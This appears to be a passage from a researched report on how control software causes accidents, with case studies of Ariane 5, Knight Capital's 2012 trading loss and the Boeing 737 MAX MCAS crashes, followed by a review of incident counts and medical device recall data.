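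Le Lann's account is closer to the board's than he suggests. According to the board, the failure was dangerous because both units ran the same software and the programme had prepared only for random failures. Both accounts also describe a requirements error. Le Lann was also promoting his own method, in which engineers prove that a design meets its requirements before anyone builds it. A proof based on the wrong trajectory would not have saved the rocket. His answer was that the method forces engineers to ask for the range of every such variable at the start. That is plausible, but this accident cannot test it.

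The disagreement affects accident counts, because someone who accepts Le Lann's argument could leave Ariane 5, and similar accidents with it, out of a list of software failures. Nuseibeh collected five explanations of the accident: faults in programming, design, requirements, testing and project management. He considered all of them valid. He added that they came from researchers because the people who build such systems were much less eager to accept the blame.

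### Knight Capital's dormant code

Knight Capital handled about 10 per cent of all trading in listed American shares in 2011 and 2012. It sent many of its orders to the market through an automatic router called SMARS. The router received a customer's order, known as a parent order. Depending on how many shares were available, it then sent out one or more smaller child orders without human approval.

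The router's program contained an old function called Power Peg. While Knight used it, another piece of code counted the shares that the child orders had bought or sold, and the router stopped sending them once the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers, where it could still run. In 2005 Knight moved the counting code to an earlier point in the program and did not retest Power Peg. After that change, Power Peg would have kept sending child orders after the parent order was complete. For seven years this had no effect, because no order activated it.

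The New York Stock Exchange planned to open a new programme for small investors' orders on 1 August 2012, and Knight wrote code for the router so that its customers could take part. Knight meant this code to replace Power Peg, and reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no setting attached to each order. A "yes" sent the order to the new programme on a server with the new code, but started Power Peg on a server with the old code.

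Knight began installing the new code on 27 July, a few servers at a time. According to the SEC, a technician failed to copy it to one of the eight servers. Knight did not have a second technician check the installation and had no written procedure requiring such a check.

*The Knight Capital Disaster* gives a different account of this step, told second- or third-hand and based partly on people who worked at the firm. According to this account, one server was down for maintenance on the day of the installation, and a script skipped it and reported success. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) also mentions a script that failed silently, although it describes the installation as manual in the same sentence. The SEC's order mentions no script and lists eight servers, while *The Knight Capital Disaster* lists ten. The SEC's version deserves more weight because the agency had access to the firm's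 records, but the script remains possible. In both versions, one server kept the old code and nobody noticed.

### Forty-five minutes of trading

From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, the router processed some orders for early trading, and one of Knight's internal systems began sending emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". A group of employees received 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff did not generally read them when they came in. Nobody acted on these warnings before the opening or used them to find the problem afterwards.

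When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which rapidly sent child orders regardless of how many shares it had already traded. Another part of Knight's system recorded the parent orders as complete but did not pass this information to the router.

The eighth server, later joined by others, turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. The trades covered more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 of the stocks, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not have in the other 74. Knight lost more than $460 million closing these positions.

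In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10 per cent while Knight accounted for more than half of the trading. As a result, some other investors paid more or received less than they otherwise would have, while others got a better price.

Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, so its technicians searched for the cause while the router kept trading. As one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, a common response when software misbehaves after an update. This returned those servers to the previous version, which contained Power Peg, and further customer orders began to activate it there as well. The SEC found that this worsened the problem but gave no figure for how much of the loss came afterward.

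### The missing limits around the router

Knight checked orders before they reached the router but did little to check what came out. No control compared the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it. One control limited an order's price to within 9.5 per cent of the best price on the market, but it did not apply to orders for the day's first auction that arrived before the market opened, which included all 212 orders.

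The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop any trading. Senior staff saw the account growing when the market opened but could not quickly tell why, because it held positions from several sources. Their risk-monitoring program raised no alarms and did not display the limits, so staff had to remember them. The program also fell behind when trading was heavy, as it was that morning.

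Less than a year earlier, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million through a different automated system. In October 2011, one trading desk was still using data from a weekend test on Monday morning, and its system generated price quotes from that data. Knight corrected that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not investigate whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

Knight also reviewed its controls because of a rule that the SEC had adopted in 2010. The reviewers listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The SEC's order does not describe a hazard analysis of the router, which would have started with that question.

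The SEC thought that a simple double-check of the installation, a system for acting on the emails, or a retest of Power Peg in 2005 could have averted the accident. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the 2010 rule on risk controls. The firm settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no court examined them. Because the SEC was also investigating whether Knight had broken that rule, its order details the missing procedures but contains little about why programmers reused the flag or left the old code in place.

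Knight's parent company lost about three quarters of its market value in two days, according to *Software is infrastructure*. It survived on $400 million of emergency financing, according to *The Knight Capital Disaster*, and merged with a competitor the following year.

### One failed by stopping, the other by carrying on

In both accidents, the code at fault no longer served a purpose. The alignment routine had finished its work before lift-off, and Power Peg had been obsolete since 2003. The alignment routine depended on the rocket's trajectory, and Power Peg depended on the position of the counting code. Both of these later changed, and the people who changed them did not retest the old code.

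The past record of either program would have misled a forecaster. For the Ariane 5 inertial unit, the forecaster might have used its flights on Ariane 4 as a reference class. None of those flights had failed in this way, but on the new trajectory both units were bound to fail on the first flight. Leveson says that a change of environment makes all earlier experience with a program irrelevant to its safety, which was true of this change but is too strong for small ones. Power Peg had caused no trouble between 2005 and 2012 because it had not run, so those seven years provide no evidence of its failure rate.

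The accidents involved different kinds of mistake. Ariane 5 was lost through a requirements error, and both of its inertial reference units failed because they were identical. Knight's new code worked as intended where it was installed, but one of the eight servers didn't have it. The problem spread when technicians removed the new code from the other seven. Even a perfect review of that code would not have shown that it was missing from a server.

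The most important difference is how the software behaved after something went wrong. Ariane 5's inertial units should have kept running, but they shut down, whereas Knight's router failed to stop. The official remedies are therefore almost opposite. The board recommended that no sensor should stop sending its best estimate, while the SEC faulted Knight for having no way to halt the router when it behaved abnormally. Both were right about their own case, because a trading firm can disconnect from the market and lose some business, but a rocket that has just taken off cannot safely do without guidance. Designers need to know whether their system can safely stop before they can decide what its software should do after an error.

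Even on Ariane 5, a computer shutting down was only part of the failure, because the main computer kept steering with meaningless data. Leveson compared the accident with four other spacecraft losses of the late 1990s and found that in every case the software had done something wrong rather than simply stopped working. A back-up that takes over when a computer stops working would not have helped in most of these cases.

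Nobody could have saved the Ariane 5 rocket in the two seconds before it broke up. Knight's staff had 45 minutes to act, and emails had been arriving for an hour and a half before that. They could have stopped the losses at any moment by disconnecting the router, but they did not know which system was at fault, and nobody had told them when to disconnect it without first identifying the cause.

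## Accident investigations: the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, 2018 and 2019

Like Knight Capital's staff, the pilots of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners had only minutes to find the cause of a worsening problem. Soon after take-off, software repeatedly pushed the nose down without any command from them. Two cockpit switches would have stopped it. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people aboard. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157.

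### What MCAS was for

The software function involved in both crashes was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, traces MCAS to a decision about engines. In 2011 Airbus had a new, more fuel-efficient competitor to the 737, and Boeing believed it had no time to design an aircraft from scratch, so it chose to put larger engines on the 737, a 1967 design that sat close to the ground. The previous model's engines cleared the runway by only 17 inches, so Boeing mounted the new ones further forward and higher.

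This changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the angle becomes too large, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls. The new engines and their casings tended to push the nose up further when the angle was already high. Pilots also felt the control column slacken during a test manoeuvre. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American airliners, requires a smooth response in that manoeuvre. Boeing considered small metal vanes on the wings, found them insufficient and added MCAS.

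MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots normally raise or lower the nose with the control column, which moves hinged surfaces called elevators. They adjust, or trim, the stabiliser with switches on the control wheel so that they do not have to keep pulling or pushing the column. If the stabiliser is far enough out of position, the elevators may be too weak to counteract it.

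The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) took part in both foreign investigations because Boeing is an American company. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), MCAS activated when the autopilot was off, the flaps were fully retracted and the angle-of-attack reading exceeded a threshold that varied with speed. It then moved the stabiliser to lower the nose, and moved it back once the reading fell. Pilots could interrupt it with their trim switches. If the reading was still high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

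### More authority, still one sensor

Boeing originally intended MCAS for high speeds and conditions that airliners do not normally meet, and allowed it to move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Test pilots then found that the MAX also handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds. In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit more than fourfold, to 2.5 degrees.

Two senior managers approved the redesign on the morning of 30 March 2016. About three hours later, Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, asked an FAA official for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. The official agreed without knowing about the redesign. The House committee could not establish whether Forkner knew about it.

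Every MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the fuselage, but MCAS read only one on each flight, alternating between flights. Boeing had already built a version with more safeguards for a US Air Force tanker. That version used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation and switched off if the pilot pulled back on the column.

People at Boeing had noticed both weaknesses. In December 2015, an employee who did certification work on the FAA's behalf asked whether the failure of a single sensor could affect MCAS. In June 2016, after a test pilot had trouble with repeated activations, an engineer asked whether this was a safety issue. A colleague did not think it was, but added that a pilot could fight MCAS and over time end up badly out of trim, which is what happened in both crashes. Another colleague wrote that month that MCAS would shut down immediately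 if its sensor data were faulty, but it did not shut down on either of the flights that crashed. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, had approved the redesign without being familiar with MCAS's reliance on one sensor or its repeated activation.

### Six minutes on flight 302

The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) gives the fullest account of the second crash and draws on both flight recorders. The captain was 29 and had more than 8,100 flying hours, 103 of them on the MAX. The first officer was 25 and had 361 hours in total. Times below are in UTC, three hours behind local time.

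At 5:38, seconds after lift-off, the left angle-of-attack reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, while the right peaked at 15.3. The captain's control column began to shake, a warning of an imminent stall, and kept shaking almost to the end of the flight. The false reading also caused errors in the speed and altitude on his display, so they differed from the first officer's.

**At 5:39**, the captain tried to engage the autopilot, and it came on at the third attempt. MCAS stayed inactive while the autopilot was on, and the captain asked the first officer to retract the flaps. The autopilot used the false data too and put the aircraft into a descent. It disconnected at 5:39:56.

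At 5:40 the flaps finished retracting, and MCAS moved the stabiliser for nine seconds, from 4.6 to 2.1 units on a scale where 4 is neutral and 0 is fully nose-down. The captain pulled back with a force of about 90 pounds but trimmed the nose up for only two seconds. Five seconds later MCAS activated again. This time he held the trim switches for nine seconds and cancelled the second movement, though not the first. The first officer suggested using the cutout switches, which cut power to the motor that moves the stabiliser. The captain agreed, and they used them about 38 seconds after MCAS first activated. MCAS issued a third command, but the stabiliser did not move.

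At 5:41, the stabiliser was stuck nose-down, and the pilots had to keep pulling back on the control column to stay level. The engines were still near take-off power, and the aircraft exceeded its maximum speed of 340 knots, which set off another warning. The first officer tried to trim with the manual wheel and reported that it was not working, probably because the force of the air at that speed made it too hard to turn.

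**5:42.** The crew asked to return to the airport. They were pulling with an average force of 94 pounds.

At 5:43 the crew had apparently switched the power back on, since the recorder shows two brief nose-up trim inputs. Five seconds after the second input, MCAS activated for the fourth time and moved the stabiliser from 2.3 units to 1. The nose dropped to more than 40 degrees below the horizon, and the recordings ended at 5:43:44.

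### How the Lion Air crash differed

On the Lion Air aircraft, the left sensor, a replacement part that a repair company had miscalibrated, read about 20 degrees too high for the whole flight. The crew knew nothing about MCAS, because Boeing had left it out of the manual. MCAS activated more than 20 times within six minutes. The crew trimmed the nose back up after each activation, but did not fully counter the last few.

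The pilots had also stopped MCAS once, without knowing how, by extending the flaps for almost two minutes. It could not act while the flaps were extended, and it resumed when the pilots retracted them.

The same aircraft had flown with the same fault the previous day and landed safely. A third pilot, who happened to be travelling in the cockpit, recognised the problem and told the crew to use the cutout switches. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the switches, so the next crew did not learn that using them had worked.

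The Ethiopian crew had better information than the crew in the first crash. After that crash, the FAA ordered airlines to add a procedure to their manuals, and Ethiopian Airlines had done so. The pilots carried out the procedure's central step, but the aircraft still crashed.

### The hazard analysis

Boeing's hazard analysis classified an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major". The four classes, from least to most severe, are "minor", "major", "hazardous" and "catastrophic". A major failure might make the aircraft harder to control or increase the crew's workload, and had to be improbable. The class also determines how much protection a system needs, which probably explains why Boeing accepted a single sensor.

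The classification depended on Boeing's assumption, in line with FAA guidance, that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement, correct it at once without exceptional skill or strength, and follow the procedure for a runaway stabiliser if it continued. The Indian news site ThePrint reported that Boeing assumed they would recognise the failure within one second and react within another three. The Lion Air crew that landed safely had needed 3 minutes and 40 seconds to identify and stop the problem.

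Boeing had some simulator evidence for the shorter time. Its internal documents give about four seconds as a typical reaction time. But in 2012 one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to react and judged the result "catastrophic", because the pilot could no longer stop the aircraft from gaining too much speed. Boeing recorded this result in successive versions of a design document between 2015 and 2018. It never reported the result to the FAA, and no specific rule required it to.

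The simulator tests also made the failure easier to recognise than it would be in flight. The NTSB found that Boeing moved the stabiliser at the rate and for the duration of an MCAS command, up to its maximum authority, but did not simulate a false sensor reading. The test pilots therefore felt the nose drop and saw the trim wheel turn, but the control column did not shake and the two pilots' speed and altitude displays agreed. Ariane 5's engineers had made a similar omission when they simulated its flights using models of how the inertial units should behave instead of the units themselves. Boeing repeated its evaluation after increasing MCAS's authority in 2016 but kept the same classification.

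The function could also activate repeatedly. Its 2.5-degree limit applied to each activation, starting from the stabiliser's current position, so two activations without a correction could move the stabiliser by 5 degrees. The pilots' own trimming reset the function, so if they made only a short correction, the next activation could leave them worse off than before they corrected. *Flawed Assumptions Pave Path to Disaster* (Satcom Guru, 2019) questions why repeated activations did not count as unlimited authority, which would have justified at least the "hazardous" class.

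### What Boeing told regulators

Boeing had commercial reasons to make MCAS look like a small change. It wanted pilots of the previous 737 to qualify on the MAX without simulator training. Minutes of a 2013 meeting record a concern that emphasising MCAS as a new function might lead to "greater certification and training impact". Employees at the meeting agreed to use the name internally but describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to the existing speed trim system, which also moved the stabiliser automatically. This description was technically correct, but MCAS moved the stabiliser faster and for a different purpose.

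Boeing denies hiding the function. It told the committee that its employees had repeatedly described MCAS to regulators and customers by name and as a new function, and that FAA staff had observed the expanded version during certification flights. Both claims are compatible with the finding that the FAA did not understand the system, because the agency received the information in fragments, through different groups, and Boeing did not update some of the certification documents after the redesign.

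By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing. It initially kept approval of two safety analyses that covered MCAS, but delegated that too in the last months before certification. JATR (2019), a review by the FAA and nine foreign aviation authorities, asked whether poor communication was partly why nobody had dealt with MCAS's change from a "relatively benign system" to a "much more aggressive" one.

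### A requirements error set off by a hardware failure

None of these investigations attributes the crashes to a coding mistake. MCAS worked as its designers had specified. It lowered the nose when it received a high reading, and did so again five seconds after each time the pilots corrected it. In this respect the crashes resemble the Ariane 5 failure more than the accidents involving the Therac-25, whose known faults were coding errors.

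However, when the sensor was wrong, MCAS's detailed logic violated some of Boeing's broader requirements, including that MCAS must not interfere with piloting in an objectionable way and must not interfere with recovery from a dive. Testing the program only against its detailed logic would not have revealed this problem. The same difficulty arises when developers give an AI system a badly specified objective.

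The crashes also show how a random hardware failure can combine with a design fault, which in this case turned one bad sensor's readings into repeated nose-down commands. A forecaster who counted these crashes only as sensor failures would miss the risk from the design fault, which all the aircraft shared.

### The FAA's estimate of 15 more crashes

The FAA made a preliminary risk assessment on 5 November 2018, a week after the first crash, and concluded that it needed to act urgently. Two days later it issued an emergency directive requiring crews to use a revised procedure for a runaway stabiliser. The directive did not mention MCAS. Boeing described MCAS to airlines on 10 November, after some had asked for more information.

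In *Statement of Michael Stumo* (2020), the father of a passenger killed on flight 302 states that an internal FAA assessment of 3 December 2018 projected at least 15 more MAX crashes without a fix. The projection covered the fleet's whole service life and used the FAA's Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology, which estimates how many accidents an uncorrected defect would cause across a fleet. Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House committee, told a hearing in December 2019 that the projection assumed 99 out of 100 crews would respond correctly within ten seconds.

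The FAA's estimate of 15 crashes depended heavily on its assumption that 99 per cent of crews would cope with a false activation. If the FAA multiplied the expected number of false activations by the share of crews who would fail to cope, 15 crashes implied about 1,500 false activations. If one crew in ten failed, that number of activations would lead to 150 crashes. When the FAA made the estimate, there had been two known flights with the fault, and one of them had crashed. Two flights are too few to establish a rate, but they gave no reason to expect 99 per cent of crews to cope.

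According to Stumo, the FAA relied on the directive instead of requiring Boeing to fix the problem. The FAA (2020) says it regarded the directive as an interim measure and instructed Boeing to address the software immediately afterwards. These accounts can be reconciled, because the FAA asked for a software change but let the aircraft keep flying in the meantime.

Fifteen crashes spread evenly over three or four decades would mean one every two or three years, so a few more months of flying may have seemed an acceptable risk. The second crash came just over three months after the estimate. The FAA was the last aviation authority to ground the MAX, on 13 March 2019, after satellite data and evidence from the wreckage linked the two accidents.

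### The dispute over causes

The Indonesian investigators, KNKT, identified nine contributing factors in the Lion Air crash (Cranfield University, *Lion Air Flight 610*). They blamed a combination of design flaws, inadequate training and maintenance problems (Euronews, 2019). A summary of KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019) connects the faulty sensor with the incomplete defect entry after the previous flight. The investigators also thought Lion Air should have grounded the aircraft after its earlier faults, and they found 31 pages missing from the October maintenance logs (South China Morning Post, *Indonesia's Lion Air crash report calls for redesign of Boeing 737 MAX*).

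The House committee put most of the responsibility on Boeing's technical assumptions and lack of openness, and on weak oversight by the FAA. It acknowledged the maintenance problems, and noted that photographs supposedly documenting the sensor's installation showed a different aircraft. But it was investigating how Boeing designed the MAX and how the FAA approved it, which partly explains why its emphasis differs from that of the Indonesian report. Staff from only one party wrote the committee's report, although they quoted extensively from Boeing's own records.

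The disagreement over flight 302 was sharper. The Ethiopian investigators blamed only Boeing, according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023). They found that one faulty sensor triggered repeated MCAS commands, which put the aircraft into an unrecoverable dive. They also listed earlier electrical and flight control problems on the aircraft, which they argued a bird strike could not explain.

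American and French investigators agreed that MCAS had a central role but objected that the Ethiopian investigators had neglected the crew's performance. The NTSB (2022) took the unusual step of publishing its own comments because the Ethiopians had left them out of the final report. The NTSB (2023) then raised concerns about several of the report's findings. According to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*, some participants thought the pilots' performance contributed even more to the accident than the design and certification mistakes.

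Each government involved had some stake in the findings. Ethiopia owns the airline, and the United States had certified the aircraft. The flight recorder data support part of each side's case. The crew left the engines near take-off power and apparently restored power to the stabiliser while it was still out of trim. But they were also pulling hard on the control column while an alarm shook it and their instruments showed conflicting readings. Boeing's simulator tests had included the extra force needed on the column, but not the alarm or the conflicting readings.

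Better piloting might have saved the aircraft, but that does not make the original hazard analysis sound. Boeing had assumed that crews would respond promptly and correctly, but on two of the three flights with the fault, they did not. Crew errors and poor maintenance are also among the conditions in which any airliner operates, so an analysis that leaves them out will underestimate how often a design fault leads to a crash.

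### The redesign and the certification rules

The FAA allowed the MAX to return to service on 18 November 2020, after more than 40 of its staff had spent over 60,000 hours on the review. It required changes to the software that addressed each of MCAS's main weaknesses:

- MCAS now reads both sensors and has safeguards against activating on false data from one of them. Two conflicting readings do not show which sensor is wrong, but they are reason enough not to push the nose down.
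- It can activate only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and cannot activate again until the angle has returned to a low value.
- It must stop moving the stabiliser while the pilots can still control the aircraft with the column alone.

Boeing also fixed the warning that appears when the two sensors disagree. The warning was supposed to be standard but worked only if an airline had bought an optional display. Boeing added or revised eight emergency procedures and proposed more pilot training. The sensor's maker added a final independent check after repairs, and airlines had to test both sensors on every aircraft before flying it again.

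The review also found a possible failure in the flight control computers. It was extremely unlikely, but it too could move the stabiliser and require quick action from the crew. Boeing added a monitor that compares the computers and stops erroneous commands. The FAA now required that safe flight after any foreseeable stabiliser failure not depend on how quickly the crew carried out an emergency procedure. The original classification had relied on the assumption that the crew would respond quickly.

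These changes applied only to the 737 MAX, while the process that had approved MCAS remained in use for other aircraft. In *Aviation Safety and the Future of Boeing's 737 MAX*, NTSB chairman Sumwalt (2019) described seven recommendations to the FAA. They included checking whether the safety assessments of other American airliners relied on the same assumptions about pilots, and making sure those assessments considered all the alarms a failure might cause. The NTSB also wanted the FAA to develop methods for testing those assumptions and to require better diagnostic displays, so that crews facing several alarms would know what to do first.

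In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about the functions and failure modes of any system that changes an airliner's flight path without a command from the crew. In August 2024, the FAA revised its general rules on safety assessments for airliner systems, including flight controls.

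## Incident counts: how often control software causes accidents

The investigations of the four main cases explain how those accidents happened, but not how common such accidents are. To estimate that, a forecaster needs a count of accidents and a measure of how much people used the software. Researchers have counted aerospace incidents, computer-related deaths, medical device recalls and news stories, but measures of use are much harder to find.

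### Fifty-five incidents, mostly in aerospace

Over two years, two NASA teams searched mission archives, aviation reports, books, journals and websites for cases in which software behaved unexpectedly. Prokop analysed the 55 incidents they could document, dating from 1962 to 2023, in *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*. An incident qualified if it caused or nearly caused serious loss, and if programmers could, in hindsight, have written the software differently.

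Spacecraft account for 31 of the incidents, launch vehicles and aircraft for 8 each, and missiles for 2. The other six are well-known medical and commercial cases. People died in seven incidents, 19 led to the loss of a vehicle or a whole mission, and 12 were close calls. The list includes the Therac-25, Ariane 5 and the 737 MAX, but not Knight Capital. All the Therac-25 overdoses count as one incident, and the two MAX crashes count as another.

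In 47 of the 55 incidents (85 per cent), the software produced wrong output. In the other eight, it stopped or fell badly behind. Prokop judged that restarting the computer would have cleared the problem in only four cases, or 7 per cent. In 22 cases (40 per cent), additional code could have prevented the incident. That code was typically missing because nobody had anticipated the situation or written a requirement for it. Traditional programming mistakes, such as race conditions, accounted for only ten incidents.

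Prokop classes nine incidents (16 per cent) as "unknown-unknowns", meaning that the project could not reasonably have discovered the problem beforehand, but calls this category highly subjective. Its inclusion of the 737 MAX is hard to accept, because a Boeing employee had asked about MCAS's reliance on a single sensor years before the crashes. Prokop's coding of Ariane 5 as wrong output is also debatable, because it describes the main computer's steering commands but not the two inertial units, which shut down.

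Reclassifying one incident changes a percentage by less than two points, but reclassifying several would matter in a category of nine. Prokop does not report how often people coding the incidents separately would have agreed. *Software Error Incident Categorizations in Aerospace* (Prokop, 2023), an earlier version with 47 incidents, put missing code at 30 per cent, or about 14 incidents, and unforeseeable problems at 20 per cent. Eight more incidents could raise the missing-code count to 22 only if all eight involved missing code, so the teams probably reclassified some of the original cases. The share with wrong output is the more dependable result, as it barely changed, from 87 to 85 per cent.

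Even so, it describes accidents rather than software faults in general. When a computer stops, a restart or a backup may fix the problem before it does any harm, in which case the fault never becomes an incident. Restarting could fix most software faults and still look almost useless in a list of accidents, because the list contains mainly the faults that restarting did not fix.

The list is also incomplete. It leaves out the Airbus A330 that lost all three primary flight control computers in Taipei in 2020, and two incidents from 2005 that the National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) describes. In one, faulty logic left a failing computer controlling the fuel on an Airbus A340, and one engine lost power. In the other, a Boeing 777 climbed 2,000 feet while its pilot was trying to descend, after software failed to recheck a sensor that had already broken. Both aircraft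 landed safely, which may be why these incidents are less well known.

### Five spacecraft and no successful missions

The five spacecraft accidents that Leveson compared are all on Prokop's list, so they are not independent evidence of how software fails. Leveson's comparison does add detail about the organisations involved. At the Mars Climate Orbiter project, 30 years of successful navigation had encouraged the belief that orbiting Mars was routine. Engineers spent four months fixing files produced by ground software. Within a week the corrected files showed signs of a new problem, but the team kept relying on them without extra checks, and the spacecraft entered the Martian atmosphere too low.

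Managers of the Titan rocket that carried the Milstar satellite considered its software mature and had halved their support for monitoring its development and testing. On launch day, while the rocket was still on the ground, the software showed no rotation when it should have registered the Earth's, and no one was assigned to check the reading.

Leveson found complacency in all five projects and unclear responsibilities in every accident report. But she selected projects that had failed. Successful missions may also have had overworked staff and ignored warnings, and without a comparison group we can't tell how much these conditions raise the chance of an accident. She also found that several official reports blamed the software without looking closely at how its developers had made the error, so people who classify accidents from such reports often can't tell why the software behaved as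 it did.

### Counting deaths

In *Knowing Machines*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie tried to count all computer-related accidental deaths worldwide up to the end of 1992. He started from reports that the computer scientist Peter Neumann had gathered in a professional newsletter, then looked for an official inquiry or independent investigation into each case. He put the total at 1,100 ± 1,000 deaths. A strict definition could reduce it to about 100, while correcting for unreported cases might double it.

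MacKenzie attributed only 30 of the deaths to software errors. Two of the dead were Therac-25 patients. The other 28 were American soldiers in Saudi Arabia, killed in 1991 by an Iraqi missile that a Patriot air defence battery had failed to track. A tiny rounding error in the battery's timekeeping grew for as long as it ran, and it had been running for more than 100 hours. Restarting it took at most 90 seconds and would have reset the error. The army had warned users about very long running times, and the corrected software arrived the day after the attack. This is the only incident with wrong output that Prokop thinks a restart would have fixed.

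Most of the remaining deaths came from problems in how people and computers interacted. Three airliner disasters account for 816 deaths, about three quarters of the total: a crash in Antarctica in 1979, and the shooting down of a Korean airliner in 1983 and an Iranian one in 1988. In the Iranian case, the American warship's computer system correctly tracked the airliner as climbing, but the crew believed it was descending towards them. Not counting the two shootdowns as computer accidents would cut the total by more than half.

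Sources disagree about the number of deaths even in well-documented accidents. For the Therac-25, MacKenzie counts two deaths, Prokop four and the National Research Council more than five, although the case histories support three. The Council may have confused overdoses with deaths. For the radiation overdoses in Panama, Prokop counts 15 deaths, while a list by the trade publication eWeek gives five.

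*Thirty Years of Software Problems in the News* (Ko, Dosono and Duriseti, 2014) used newspaper and magazine articles. Of the search terms the researchers tried, only "glitch" usually referred to software. "Bug" mostly returned articles about insects and illness, and "error" returned articles about sport. The search for "glitch" found 386,381 articles from 1980 to 2012, which an algorithm grouped into 58,577 stories. The researchers read the articles behind 6,705 of these stories, favouring those with the most coverage, and found that 3,977 concerned software problems.

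Most of the stories described frustration or a delay of a few hours, but about one a month involved a death, an injury or a threat to someone's access to food or shelter. In a test, the three researchers agreed perfectly on which stories had these serious consequences, so this classification is reliable. The count still excludes what journalists leave out, and a reporter may hesitate to call a fatal accident a glitch. The stories also cover all kinds of software, including government systems that stopped pensions by recording living people as dead, so accidents caused by control software must make up only part of the monthly figure.

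Ko and colleagues found that reports of severe consequences were increasing. But people were using far more software by 2012 than in 1980, so the risk per use could have fallen.

### Hardware and software in the same records

Comparing software with hardware requires a dataset that records both, and American medical device recalls come close. In a recall, a manufacturer corrects or withdraws a product that breaks the FDA's rules, usually because it is defective or poses a risk to health. Recall data therefore cover discovered faults, whether or not they injured anyone.

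The National Research Council cites an FDA study of recalls in the 1990s. Alemzadeh, Iyer and colleagues (2013) searched the descriptions of later recalls for computer-related words, then read the likely cases. In *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025) used the FDA's cause categories for devices cleared through the 510(k) process, which is for products similar to ones already on sale. *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* covers devices that need stricter approval.

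| Source | Recalls examined | Recalls attributed to software |
|---|---|---|
| National Research Council | 3,140, from 1992 to 1998 | 242 (7.7 per cent) |
| Alemzadeh and colleagues | 5,294, from 2006 to 2011 | 778 (14.7 per cent) |
| Chen and colleagues | 43,100, of 510(k) devices | 3,715 (9 per cent) |
| *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* | 193, of high-risk devices | 21 (10.9 per cent) |

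Software was a minority cause in all four studies, but the differences between them do not establish a trend, because they cover different devices and define software causes differently. Manufacturers supplied most of the causes in Chen and colleagues' data, and a quarter of the recalls are labelled "other" or "under investigation". One widely reported figure, 24 per cent for 2011, came from an FDA chart whose sources the agency had not explained, according to FDAnews' *Expert Questions Recall Numbers, Advises Better Testing Procedures* (2012).

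The result also depends on whether one counts recalls or devices. Alemzadeh and colleagues classified 1,210 recalls as computer-related. Software caused 778 of them, more than four times as many as the 179 caused by faults in circuits and other computer hardware. But the hardware recalls covered 4.2 million devices and the software recalls only 2.3 million. The average hardware recall affected about 24,000 devices, eight times as many as the average software recall. One possible reason is that many of the software recalls involved large hospital systems, which manufacturers sell in small numbers.

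How often software is at fault varies greatly by product. Between 1990 and 2000, software problems led to recalls of more than 200,000 pacemakers and implanted defibrillators, 41 per cent of all such devices recalled.

In one study, software caused 2 of the 43 most serious recalls of high-risk devices. In Alemzadeh and colleagues' data, it caused 14 of the 42 most serious recalls, more than any other single category, but that data included only computer-related recalls.

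For devices that use AI, Chen and colleagues attribute 46 per cent of recalls to software. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* puts the share at 75 per cent. A product that consists mostly of software has few other parts that can fail, so neither figure shows that these devices are unusually unreliable. Chen and colleagues list 162 recalls for 878 AI devices, or about 18 per hundred, against 26 per hundred for other devices. Many of the AI devices are new and their faults have had less time to appear, so the lower rate does not show that they are safer.

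Changes to software are a recurring source of faults. Of the 242 software recalls in the 1990s study, 192 came from defects that developers introduced while maintaining a product. Knight Capital also failed after a change to its software, and Ariane 5 failed after the rocket changed but the program did not.

MacKenzie attributed 48 deaths in his count to physical causes and 30 to software errors. Nearly all the physical cases involved suspected electromagnetic interference, such as radio signals disrupting a computer, and many were disputed. He warned that interference and software errors usually leave no physical trace. A broken part often survives even an air crash, so investigators are likely to miss more software faults than broken parts. This makes hardware's share of accidents look larger than it is.

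### An accident with both kinds of cause

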